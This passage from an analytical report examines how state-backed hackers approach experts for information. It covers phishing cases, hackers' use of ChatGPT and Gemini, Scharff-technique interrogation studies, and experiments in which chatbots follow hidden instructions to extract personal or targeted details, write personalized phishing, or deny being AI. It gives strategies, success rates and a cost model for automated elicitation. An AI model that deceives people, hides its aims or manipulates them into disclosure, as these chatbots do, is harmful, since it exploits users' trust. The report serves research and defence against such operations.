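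The link led to a genuine Google page, where Alecci would have given an outside app full access to her email. The app's owner doesn't need the victim's password, and the access can continue after the victim changes it. Alecci repeatedly asked for a different way to see the documents. After almost a month, the hackers sent another link that worked the same way.

Citizen Lab thinks the scandal was probably real and the X account was probably the hackers' work. A reporter who looked up the whistleblower would have found news coverage, photographs and posts in which he answered commenters. But the hackers made their approach less convincing by changing the sender's name partway through an email thread, from one false identity to that of an American China researcher.

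The paid approaches to ICIJ's reporters came from supposed consultancies rather than sources. One of them sent a document link that resembled those Chinese state-backed hackers had used while impersonating ICIJ journalists. The sender, who called himself Gregory Thompson, said his New York firm was studying Chinese transnational repression for a client. The reporters were investigating the same subject. ICIJ has not published an analysis of what the link did.

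If the resemblance is more than a coincidence, the kind of consulting offer that recruiters make had become a way to deliver a phishing link. Different people might still be doing the recruiting and the phishing. The other supposed consultancy, which offered $300, did not name a topic, and ICIJ does not mention it sending a link.

### What the hackers asked language models to do

AI companies have seen some of these approaches being prepared. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) describes accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They typically had ChatGPT write a short, formal email from an academic, industry or conference persona, in English, Japanese or Chinese. Then they adjusted the tone, swapped in regional terms or added a reference to a particular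 institution.

OpenAI could connect these accounts to real attacks because at least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The users were also developing malware that resembled a program called HealthKick or GOVERSHELL. Brown and colleagues found that emails to Uyghur and Tibetan organizations from "Amelia Chavez", supposedly a researcher at a human rights institute, led to a version of that program. They found no evidence that she or the institute existed.

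The errors are also similar. OpenAI's users left implausible contact details in their signature blocks, and one of the Chavez emails contained three different names, which Citizen Lab suggests may be an AI system's mistake. A sender who wanted a reply would likely have fixed these errors after rereading the email, so the hackers probably sent at least some messages with little checking.

The users also looked into automating the whole process with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Software would read web pages, compile a list of targets and write each person something likely to interest them. OpenAI couldn't confirm that they built the software. The company found that ChatGPT had saved the users time and improved their language without giving them any new ability to attack.

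Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes how hackers used Google's Gemini model in late 2025. APT42, an Iranian group, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that the person would respond to. It also used Gemini to look for official email addresses and to translate in both directions, which would help it read replies. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, used the model to research job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies.

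In one case, hackers whom Google has not tied to any country used Gemini to look for email addresses, and shortly afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. Most chatbot records end before the phishing stage, so analysts have to guess whether the user went ahead.

Google also warns of "rapport-building phishing", in which a model keeps up a believable conversation until the victim trusts the sender. None of the operations it describes clearly includes this. The examples concern research, personas and translation, and a person could still have written or approved each reply. In a May update, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a shift towards AI agents that carry out several steps of an operation on their own. Its main example was an agent probing a Japanese technology firm's computer systems, rather than trying to win an expert's trust.

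Some of this work now happens where the companies can't see it. In 2026 Genians examined servers that Kimsuky used to control its malware and found three programs for running language models on one's own computer. The group had configured one of them to answer questions from a collection of documents. The servers also contained speech transcription software and saved Korean-language tutorials on AI programming. Genians judged that the hackers were still learning.

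An intelligence service could use such a system to search hundreds of experts' replies for anything about sanctions, though Genians doesn't report which documents Kimsuky had loaded.

Kimsuky uses AI to produce the decoy documents that victims see when they open a malicious file. Two of them, made about two weeks apart, had creation times of 5:00:04 and 5:00:44 a.m., which suggests that a scheduled program generated them. Genians has since published a follow-up report on Kimsuky creating decoys with an AI agent.

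The newest finding concerns different targets, cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. In November 2026, Google described suspected North Korean hackers who used AI-enabled deception and misused AI coding assistants to break into these firms (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). None of these reports measures whether experts answer AI-drafted messages more often than those Kimsuky and Charming Kitten were already sending in 2022.

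### How investigators decide who sent a message

Investigators link attacks mostly through things the hackers reuse. GLITTER CARP had a large network of websites, but it often used the same servers for its fake login pages, its lookalike sites and the invisible images that let it track when someone opened an email. An activist in Britain and an organization in Taiwan could therefore compare their emails and find the same attacker. Language can also help. Genians found North Korean spellings, which differ from the South Korean standard, on Kimsuky's servers, although a careful impostor could imitate them.

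Linking messages to each other is easier than linking them to a government. Citizen Lab has high confidence that both groups it describes are affiliated with the Chinese state. It bases this partly on simplified Chinese text, including a placeholder page on a domain GLITTER CARP registered to impersonate ICIJ. Such text is modest evidence, as it was in the Nimbus Hub case. The choice of targets is more persuasive, because few besides the Chinese government would want access to the email of Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists and the journalists who write about them.

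Citizen Lab has only medium confidence that the hackers were private contractors. It argues that GLITTER CARP's targets were too varied for a government unit, and that SEQUIN CARP's repeated use of one failed technique suggests a small budget. Leaked files from I-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, show that such firms sell cheap operations to state agencies. But a government office can also lack money or fail to come up with new techniques, so the repetition is weak evidence about who employed the hackers.

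The evidence about who was behind the false Maloney pointed to three Iranian groups. The friendly opening resembled Charming Kitten's, the web addresses resembled those of TA455, which is known for fake recruitment, and the remote-control software was a type only a third group was known to use. Proofpoint offers five possible explanations, including a shared supplier, staff who changed teams, and an agency that hired more than one contractor. It tracks the sender as a new group and has not confirmed who is responsible.

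Google links the people who deceived Giles to Russia's foreign intelligence service with only low confidence. Responsibility can be just as unclear in North Korean cases. The security company Trellix found emails to diplomats with invitations timed to coincide with real international meetings. It assessed that Kimsuky had sent them, though some signs fitted operators based in China (The Hacker News, 2025). DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) reports that files stolen from a hacker who apparently worked for Kimsuky contained Chinese-language tools.

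A recipient rarely needs to know which group is behind a request. Proofpoint could not name the group that impersonated Maloney, but anyone who phoned Brookings could have found out that the real Maloney had not written.

### Answers that leave no trace

Most of these methods need a link, a file or a server. To find out whom else SEQUIN CARP had approached, Citizen Lab searched a public database for links built like the one Alecci received, and found a reporter who covers the Pentagon. A question about sanctions policy sent from a free email account contains nothing similar to search for.

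The victim has little reason to raise the alarm. Someone who typed a password into a fake page may notice strange logins, and an employer may find malware on a laptop. But an expert who wrote 800 words for a supposed journal editor received a thank-you note and may only be disappointed that the article never appeared.

Pure elicitation is therefore probably undercounted, and by more than phishing is. Proofpoint recorded Kimsuky's harmless-looking emails, but it already knew the group's habits and lookalike domains, and it could read its customers' mail. It would not have had that access to a retired diplomat's personal account, or that knowledge of a new group that had never sent anyone a malicious file. The size of the undercount is unknown because the missing exchanges look like ordinary correspondence to everyone except the sender.

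## Laboratory experiments on what people give away in conversation

Researchers study elicitation in the laboratory by deciding what both people know at the start and then counting the facts that pass between them. Most of these experiments are by Pär Anders Granhag, Simon Oleszkiewicz and their colleagues, and concern the Scharff technique, named after a German interrogator of the Second World War.

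*Eliciting Information from Sources and Suspects* (May, 2017) describes how Hanns Scharff, who worked in the textile business until the German military drafted him, questioned hundreds of captured American and British airmen. He first watched his colleagues' interrogations and noticed that prisoners said little and tried to work out what the interrogator wanted so that they could withhold it. But they saw no point in hiding what the interrogator already knew, so a prisoner who thought Scharff knew nearly everything had little left to protect.

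One of those prisoners, the American colonel Hub Zemke, was sure that Scharff had got something out of him but didn't have "the slightest idea what". Scharff's reputation rests largely on recollections like this from former prisoners and colleagues, which can't establish how much he learned.

In the version of elicitation that researchers test, the questioner is friendly and asks very little. He recounts what he already knows and leaves the other person room to add to it. If he wants a particular fact, he states it as though he knew it and waits for the other person to confirm or correct him. He treats anything new as familiar or unimportant. A well-informed colleague at a conference might behave much the same way without intending to deceive anyone.

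The researchers usually compare this with the "direct approach", which mixes open and specific questions. The US Army's interrogation manual recommends starting with it, and in one survey 81 per cent of military interrogators said they typically did.

### A phone call about a bomb plot

May and Granhag tested the technique on 93 psychology students at the University of Kiel. Each student had up to 20 minutes to study 24 facts about an invented political group that planned to bomb a shopping mall, and then spoke to a police contact by phone. The students had to imagine that they needed help from the police but sympathized with the group, so they should reveal neither too little nor too much. The researchers promised cinema tickets for striking this balance but raffled them instead. Students could hold facts back but not invent any, and they kept their notes in front of them during the call.

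The interviewer already knew 12 of the 24 facts, but the students weren't told this. In the direct calls, the interviewer asked an open question and then three specific ones, such as the date of the attack, repeating any that the student didn't answer. In the Scharff calls, the interviewer spent about three minutes recounting the 12 known facts. The interviewer also invited the student to add to them and, instead of asking the three specific questions, stated the answers for the student to confirm. Some students heard the invitation first and others the three claims, but the order made no clear difference.

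Two coders independently counted the facts each student gave away that the interviewer had not known, up to 12. Students gave away an average of 1.8 in the direct calls and 4.0 or 4.5 in the Scharff calls, depending on the order.

Most of the difference came from the open invitation, which produced 2.3 to 2.7 new facts in the Scharff calls but 0.6 in the direct calls. May and Granhag think this is because the students wanted to seem cooperative. A student who has just heard 12 facts can't appear helpful by repeating them and has to offer something else.

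### What people thought they had revealed

After the call, the students were given a list of all 24 facts and marked the ones they thought they had revealed. On a second copy, they marked the ones they thought the interviewer had known beforehand.

Students in the direct calls believed they had given away 4.4 new facts on average, more than twice the true number. Students in the Scharff calls gave away more than those in the direct calls but believed they had given away fewer, 3.2 on average.

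The underestimate was small, about one fact, and roughly a third of the students in the Scharff calls didn't underestimate at all. In the direct calls, 87 per cent of students overestimated, and by a larger margin. The overestimate is easy to explain, since nobody had told them that the interviewer already knew half the facts.

Poor memory is probably not the main cause of either error. The students also misjudged what the interviewer had known. In the Scharff calls they thought, on average, that the interviewer had already known two of the three facts presented to them as claims. In the direct calls almost nobody thought the interviewer had already known those facts. A student who said "right" when the interviewer mentioned the date of the attack may have remembered doing so but thought the interviewer already knew the date.

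When somebody reports a suspicious call, "I only told them what they already knew" may be an honest account, but it rests on a guess about what the caller knew, and the caller may have encouraged that guess. A security officer would learn more from a list of everything the person told the caller.

People may also misjudge what others have said. In an experiment with 180 participants, groups of three prepared together, and researchers then interviewed each member separately. Those interviewed with the Scharff technique overestimated how much the rest of their group had revealed. In the same way, the harbour engineer might assume that the dredging contractor had already told the consultancy about the water depth.

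### Whether people could name what the questioner wanted

The Kiel researchers asked students only to rate how difficult it was to understand what the interviewer was after, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Students in the Scharff calls averaged 4.5 and those in the direct calls 3.3. These ratings don't show whether the students correctly identified what the interviewer wanted.

In a Norwegian experiment with 37 military intelligence officers, about half first had two and a half hours of training in the Scharff technique, while the others used whatever methods they liked. Each officer then made audio calls to two students, one after the other. Each student knew 36 facts about a planned bombing, 24 of them new to the officer. The students received 200 kroner (about $23), could earn another 500 for striking the right balance, and were free to lie.

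The untrained officers asked an average of 34 questions per call, compared with 7.5 for the trained officers. The untrained officers also put more pressure on the students and showed disappointment more often. Their students felt it was easier to tell what the officer wanted. However, when the researchers compared the students' lists of what the officer wanted with the officers' own lists, the students did equally poorly with trained and untrained officers. Students who felt it was easy to tell what the officer wanted were not reliably more accurate.

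So a recipient who leaves a call sure that the caller was interested in the funding decision may be wrong, even if the caller asked about it repeatedly. The Norwegian students had some advantages over such a recipient, because they knew they were talking to an intelligence contact about the bombing.

The two groups of officers learned about the same amount. Students gave trained officers 4.9 new facts and untrained officers 4.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students who spoke to trained officers thought they had revealed 5.4 new facts, close to the truth, while those who spoke to untrained officers thought they had revealed 7.3. The trained officers therefore avoided the exaggerated impression that a long series of questions creates, but they didn't leave students thinking they had said less than they had.

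In the Norwegian experiment, the students were equally willing to talk again to trained and untrained officers. The researchers had expected people who think they have said little to be more willing to talk again, which is plausible.

### Replications and null results

Oleszkiewicz's thesis *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016) reports three experiments, the last of which varied how willing participants were to cooperate and how much they knew. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman questioned each participant three times for *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017). For *Eliciting information from human sources* (2017), the same researchers trained police informant handlers.

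| Experiment | New information, compared with other questioning | People's estimate of what they revealed in Scharff interviews |
|---|---|---|
| First published test | About the same | Lower than after specific questions |
| 60 people, by phone | More | Too low |
| 90 people, by phone | More | Too low |
| 119 people, face to face | More, if the interviewer's claims were all correct | Too low |
| 200 people, differing in willingness and knowledge | More, especially from less willing people | Too low |
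| 93 students at Kiel | More | Too low |
| 66 students, three interviews each | More | Slightly too low, but not significantly |
| 180 people in groups of three | About the same | Too low |
| 64 Norwegian police handlers as interviewers | More | About right |
| 37 Norwegian military officers as interviewers | About the same | About right |

The researchers blamed the first null result on a disorganized use of the technique and changed the order of the tactics in later experiments. Their explanation may be correct, but they reached it after seeing the result.

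People underestimated what they had revealed mainly when the interviewer followed a script, and their estimates were roughly right with professional interviewers. The scripted direct approach may also be a weak comparison, because a skilled person would not try to draw out a stranger by asking a few blunt questions at the start of a call. The Norwegian officers who used their own methods did about as well as their trained colleagues, although the trained police handlers did better than untrained ones.

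Most of these experiments come from one small circle of researchers. According to idw, a German science news service, the US High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group paid for two of the three studies in Oleszkiewicz's thesis but took no part in designing or running them. The interrogation group questions terrorism suspects and had an interest in finding a method that worked. The researchers have published several null results, which is somewhat reassuring, but experiments by people with no stake in the technique would be more reassuring.

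### Confirming and correcting

Suppose the caller from the consultancy remarks that the ministry will presumably fund the new container terminal first. If only two upgrades are under consideration, the engineer reveals that the other will come first just by saying no. If there were ten, a bare "no" would rule out only one, but an engineer who knows the answer may well go on to give it.

The case file for the Norwegian officers contained pairs of possibilities, such as an attack at one of two shopping malls, on a Friday or the following Monday. An officer could name either mall, and a clear "yes" or "no" would show which was the target. The coders didn't count silence or an ambiguous "hmm" as revealing anything, but a real questioner might learn something from either, particularly if the other person had been talking freely until then.

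In the experiment with 119 people, interviewers who made only correct claims obtained more new information than those who mixed correct and incorrect ones, although security briefings often warn that people find it hard to leave a mistake uncorrected. In *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz compared claims that participants could confirm with claims they had to deny. Both produced more new information than direct questions, but participants who only had to confirm claims found it harder to tell what the interviewer was after and overestimated the interviewer's knowledge by more.

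This makes sense, because a wrong claim reveals a gap in the questioner's knowledge, while a correct one hides that he was guessing. But the participants had no professional pride in an imaginary bomb plot. A specialist who hears a mistake about her own field might feel a stronger urge to correct it, which these experiments don't test.

A questioner can seem well informed without claiming to be. In *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016), interviewers recounted the same known facts, but some first announced that they already had most of the important information. Participants thought the interviewers who made no such announcement knew more, and in a second experiment they searched less actively for gaps in those interviewers' knowledge. Each experiment had only 60 participants. The interviewer ended the call before they could reveal anything, so the study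 measured impressions and not disclosure.

Anyone can collect background facts from public sources, as the Nimbus Hub users did, so a caller's familiarity with a subject isn't evidence that they are entitled to discuss it. It isn't evidence of bad intent either, since honest specialists are also well informed.

### People warned beforehand, and people questioned online

Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020), in *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, tested whether advance advice helped by telling half of their 120 participants to think carefully about what the interviewer already knew and offer only that. Interviewers then used either the Scharff technique or direct questions.

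The advice didn't work. Participants who received it revealed an average of 1.62 facts that the interviewer already knew, compared with 1.65 for the others. In the Scharff interviews, participants with the advice tried more ways of resisting, but the researchers concluded that both kinds of interview might hold up about equally well against such resistance in gathering new information.

The advice required people to judge what the interviewer knew, and the Scharff technique distorts that judgement. A rule against discussing the subject would not depend on it, but participants in these experiments can't adopt one because they have to appear cooperative. The researchers also told people about a strategy but gave them little practice in using it, and they recommended testing more thorough training.

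Online conversations could work differently. Rapport-based techniques are typically meant for face-to-face use, according to CREST's *Eliciting information in online interactions*, but many approaches to experts begin with a written message. Someone typing a reply can pause, reread it or show it to a colleague before sending it, though the questioner also has time to prepare.

Levtova (2019) ran an online interrogation with 252 participants for a student thesis, *Eliciting intelligence using the Scharff-technique*. Making claims hid the questioner's aims better than asking direct questions did, and made the questioner seem more knowledgeable.

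### What a role-play leaves out

Most participants were students, typically in their early twenties, playing someone they had read about less than an hour earlier. They risked losing cinema tickets or about $55 if they said too much, while someone who does the same about a real employer could lose their job.

The students also knew they were being interviewed and that they should hold something back. An expert who agrees to an ordinary consulting call may not be on guard at all, so the experiments could understate how much people give away. They could also overstate it, because the instructions required students to say something, whereas an expert can delete the message. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the average of about four facts can't serve as an estimate of what an expert would reveal.

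May and Granhag suggest that the technique might work even better outside the laboratory, because real sources try harder to resist and it exploits their ways of resisting. That could be right for a detainee or an informant who must keep talking, but a professional determined to resist can end the conversation.

Some experts might also be more eager to talk than students. They have spent years on their subject and like to get the details right, and academia often rewards them for explaining things to strangers. Others might be more guarded. An engineer at a frontier AI lab may have signed a confidentiality agreement and learned which topics to avoid, while a student with a sheet of 24 facts has no such habits.

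The scoring gives every fact equal weight, so a student who revealed the number of people in the group scored the same as one who revealed the date of the attack. One remark by an expert about an unannounced decision could matter more than an hour of background, so the number of facts revealed is a poor measure of the harm.

The calls lasted minutes, and even the repeated-interview experiment stopped at three interviews, far short of Kimsuky's long correspondence with experts. The experiments also don't cover paid written work, which Schultz's client and Yeo relied on. They are more relevant to unpaid conversations, such as those that might follow a conference talk, where the speaker may not remember afterwards who asked what.

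## Experiments in which AI does the asking

An officer trained in Hanns Scharff's technique can question only one person at a time, while an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once. Even a mediocre system might therefore collect more in total than a skilled interviewer. The operators in OpenAI's reports used AI mainly to translate and draft messages. Researchers have gone further and tested AI that writes to people and asks the questions itself.

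### Chatbots with instructions to collect personal details

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) paid 502 people to chat with one of 12 AI chatbots, assigned at random. Participants knew they were talking to a machine but thought the study was only about their experience of using it. They chose their own topics, and one wanted advice on changing jobs.

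The 12 chatbots combined three open language models with four sets of instructions:

- The harmless chatbots simply conversed.
- The direct chatbots asked for personal information at every turn.
- The user-benefit chatbots answered the person's question first and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbots also answered first, but added sympathy, short stories about other people's similar experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

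Software then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that included names and credit card numbers. Age, hobbies and country came up most often.

The harmless chatbots collected almost nothing. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, in similar amounts. The reciprocal ones collected significantly more than the harmless ones but significantly less than the other two.

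Zhan and colleagues still call reciprocity the clear winner, partly because people seem to have answered the reciprocal chatbots more honestly. The researchers checked a sample of participants who admitted giving false details against what they had told the recruitment site, and confirmed 40 cases. The direct and user-benefit chatbots accounted for 33 of these and the reciprocal ones for four. Participants also trusted the reciprocal chatbots about as much as the harmless ones, and none reported discomfort with them. People expressed discomfort in a third of the conversations with direct chatbots, and one said it felt like an interrogation.

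Someone who wants a few facts from each of many strangers might still choose the direct chatbot and try to weed out the false answers, but the reciprocal one would be better for keeping a person talking for months.

Much of the effect may come simply from asking in conversation. The researchers also tested a web form that offered a more personalized chat in return for personal details. Only 24 per cent of people disclosed anything on the form, compared with more than 90 per cent of those who talked to the direct, user-benefit or reciprocal chatbots.

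A few participants found the stories artificial because they came from a machine. An AI posing as a human consultant wouldn't have this problem unless the other person realized it was an AI.

### Asking for one particular thing

An intelligence service usually wants specific information rather than incidental personal details. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can steer a conversation towards one type of information. Their 84 participants, mostly university students in China, each had nine conversations in November 2024 about their studies, work or everyday life. In the targeted conversations, the chatbot helped with the task while following a hidden instruction to obtain a particular type of information, such as financial or medical information.

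The baseline chatbot had the same hidden goal and tried to be inconspicuous, but had no set strategy. Four others each used a single strategy throughout: moving gradually from a comfortable topic to a sensitive one, saying something wrong so that the person would correct it, mentioning what other people do, or giving a misleading reason for needing the information. A fifth picked among these strategies at random. The sixth, an adaptive version, estimated how willing the person was to talk and chose a strategy accordingly.

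The chatbots with strategies obtained the targeted information in 61.7 per cent of conversations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the baseline. But Zhang and colleagues also report a baseline of 32.7 per cent, alongside six success rates that range from 46.2 per cent for the weakest strategy to 73.3 per cent for the adaptive version and average about 57 per cent. The strategies tripled the success rate by the first set of figures but less than doubled it by the second. The paper doesn't reconcile the two baselines.

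The groups were also very small. Each of the seven chatbots had a targeted and an untargeted version, which made 14 groups of about six people. One unusually talkative student could noticeably change a group's result.

The weakest strategy was to say something wrong and wait for a correction. This fits the human-led experiments, in which interviewers learned more when all their claims were correct.

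Participants rated the adaptive chatbot about as highly as the baseline for trust and satisfaction. Many thought its questions were necessary for good advice, and one found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. An expert might likewise excuse a consultant's questions about a client's budget or a rival's plans because they seem necessary for the job.

One conversation came closest to workplace secrets. A participant who wanted help organizing project files told the chatbot the name of the employer's internal system and confirmed that it didn't connect to outside tools. When the chatbot asked for the login details, the participant refused, citing company policy. The policy protected the login details even though the chatbot had a plausible reason for asking, but the participant had already revealed information that would help someone write a convincing fake message from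 technical support.

### Clicks on personalized emails

Researchers don't seem to have measured how many experts answer an AI-written consulting email. The closest evidence comes from studies of spear phishing, where researchers can count clicks on a link.

The largest trial, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For employees who had information about them online, software searched the web for their email address, then small AI models summarized the results, chose an invented sender and wrote the email. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, using the same kind of information.

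| Type of email | Number sent | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by the researcher | 100 | 24.2% |

The researcher did much better than the AI. The researcher got only 24 clicks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 34 per cent, but even 16 per cent is well above the AI's 10 per cent. However, each handwritten email took seven minutes, or about half an hour of skilled work per click. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click.

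The AI models mostly chose university themes, such as conference invitations, seminars and requests to collaborate. Kimsuky and the Iranian groups use the same pretexts, so the trial is more relevant to expert outreach than a test with fake parcel notices would be. The university had warned staff that phishing emails were coming, which probably reduced clicks. It had also let the emails through its spam filter, but this may not have mattered much, since its security systems flagged only one of 3,949 emails in the researchers' tests.

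Only 6.3 per cent of the employees with the most information about them online clicked, compared with over 12 per cent of those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that models given a lot of material paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details, which made the emails less convincing. Prominent academics may also be harder to fool because they get so many invitations. The models' difficulty with long biographies would give them little lasting protection, because better models can make better use of the material.

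*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment that found no gap between AI and human experts. The 101 participants were divided into four groups. Twelve per cent clicked on the control emails, 54 per cent on emails by human experts, 54 per cent on fully automated ones and 56 per cent on ones that AI produced with human help. Each group had about 25 people, so one person's click changes a group's rate by about four percentage points.

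The journal published the article in June 2026, but the experiment dates from 2024, when the researchers released a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. They predicted that language models would soon surpass human experts at deception. The German trial doesn't refute this, because it used small models that an attacker can run on his own computer. Its researchers also tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers and got better profiles. Neither experiment used anything like today's strongest models, so both probably understate what AI-written emails can now achieve.

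In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious AI-written emails looked, because testing the emails on their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns. People probably read an email more carefully when a researcher asks for their opinion of it than when they are going through their inbox.

Even with accurate click rates, we wouldn't know how many experts would reply to a consulting offer. People can click in a second or by accident, but replying takes some thought, and the recipient has time to look up the sender first.

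### A week of messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested a much longer exchange as part of a study of romance scams. They told volunteers to expect a week of WhatsApp messages with two people, for research on how people form relationships online. One partner was a person with six hours' training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI system that imitated human texting habits and denied being an AI if asked. Of the 32 volunteers who began, 22 finished.

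On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers (46 per cent) installed it for the AI and four (18 per cent) for the human. Volunteers also sent the AI most of their messages and reported significantly more trust in it, and one called it a very good listener.

The difference in compliance is hard to interpret because the two partners recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have found the productivity tool more useful. The human partners were university staff who took part as one of their work duties, so they may not have tried as hard as someone whose income depends on the result. Volunteers had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment can't show whether they would have kept answering a stranger.

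Some volunteers briefly suspected the AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. One asked whether it was using AI to write its replies and accepted its explanation that it was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, which is plausible, though some volunteers may have noticed oddities earlier and been too polite to mention them.

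A questioner posing as a consultant might have an easier time in this respect than one posing as a friend, because clients expect consultants to be well informed. In the Scharff experiments, questioners who seemed to know a lot learned more. But a professional is likely to ask a consultant for a contract, a video call or the client's name, and none of these requests came up in the week of chatting.

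The researchers also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff made first contact and built trust, then handed victims over to senior colleagues who took the money. MI5 described a similar handover from headhunter to intelligence officer. An AI system could do the headhunter's job, while an officer still handled the few people worth recruiting.

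All 34 scam insiders interviewed since late 2024 said their operations used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Intelligence services that employ trained, salaried officers have more to gain from replacing those officers with AI.

### What people tell an honest AI interviewer

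Researchers and employers also use AI to ask questions, and can openly compare it with human interviewers. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by text, by either a person or an AI, about times they had needed help with their studies. The students knew which kind of interviewer they had.

Both kinds of interview typically lasted a little under half an hour. The AI took three seconds to produce each question and the human interviewers took 39, so the AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. Students wrote 65 per cent more text in total for the AI. Their individual answers to people tended to be longer (150 characters on average, against 112), but this difference was not statistically significant. Answers to the AI were about as specific as answers to people, averaging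 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.8.

Five of the 20 students questioned by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 questioned by a person did. Perhaps ignoring a machine feels less rude, or perhaps the AI's many follow-up questions became tiresome. An expert who tells a human caller too much out of politeness might therefore find it easier to refuse an AI, provided they know it is one.

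Guven and colleagues used a very small model, which malfunctioned on the first day and had to be revised. Their human interviewers had some training but weren't experts. A stronger model and more skilled interviewers would both have done better, but the study can't show which would have improved more.

People may find an AI easier to talk to about embarrassing things. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was watching or judging them, while others gave shallower answers because they felt no obligation to a listener. Most respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as money and crime with an AI as with a person. The samples were small, and people who dislike talking to machines had probably hung up earlier. This advantage matters less when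 the subject isn't embarrassing, such as an engineer's knowledge of a turbine.

Hiring offers far more data. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) compared AI and human interviewers in real recruitment. ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025) reports 70,884 applications, all for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and human recruiters made all the final decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The AI's interviews were more consistent, which Jabarian and Henkel associate with collecting more information relevant to hiring.

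Job applicants want to tell the interviewer about themselves, so the hiring trial provides little evidence on whether an AI can get information people mean to keep back. But the fake recruiters in the Five Eyes bulletin also interview job applicants who want to impress. The interviewer in the trial identified itself as an AI at the start of each interview, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who could choose picked the AI. If AI interviews become normal, a cover company could use them openly, and candidates would have no reason to find it odd.

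### What automation does to the cost

AI can reduce the cost of reaching people and the cost of talking to them. Let *a* be the cost of one approach and *c* the cost of one conversation. Let *r* be the chance that an approach gets a reply, and *d* the chance that a conversation yields something useful. On average, a collector needs 1/*d* conversations for each useful disclosure, and 1/*r* approaches to start each conversation. The cost per useful disclosure is therefore

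*a*/(*r* × *d*) + *c*/*d*

The numbers in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the formula works. In every row, 2 per cent of approaches get a reply (*r* = 0.02) and 5 per cent of conversations yield something useful (*d* = 0.05), so one useful disclosure takes 1,000 approaches and 20 conversations.

| Who does the work | Cost of one approach (*a*) | Cost of one conversation (*c*) | All approaches | All conversations | Cost per useful disclosure |
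|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $20 | $200 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| AI writes the approaches | $0.20 | $200 | $200 | $4,000 | $4,200 |
| AI also holds the conversations | $0.20 | $10 | $200 | $200 | $400 |

Making the approaches 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by a factor of less than six, because the conversations still cost $4,000. Automating only the conversations would save at most $4,000 and leave the $20,000 cost of the approaches, so automating both saves the most.

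The AI could be a much worse interviewer and still save money. If only one AI conversation in 200 yielded something useful, instead of one in 20, each useful disclosure would cost $4,000, slightly less than with cheap approaches followed by human conversations. But each one would also take 10,000 approaches. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of people to contact, and many subjects don't have 10,000 specialists.

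The estimate also leaves out the cost of checking the answers. If an analyst spent $100 of time on each conversation, the cheapest option would rise from $400 to $2,400. The direct chatbots in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues collected many false details, and an analyst can't easily check a claim about something unpublished. In the hiring trial, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek. An AI could do some of the checking, but a collector who relied on it might not notice its mistakes.

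Expert fees also limit the savings. If experts expect $200 for a call, each conversation costs at least $200 however cheap the AI is, and the total goes back above $4,000. Unpaid approaches, such as questions from a fake journalist, avoid this cost.

Experts may reply less often as they receive more of these messages and grow wary. If the reply rate fell to one in 500, the cheapest option would cost $2,200, while doing everything by hand would cost $204,000. A general rise in suspicion would therefore hurt careful human recruiters more than automated ones, unless the careful ones could still get replies.

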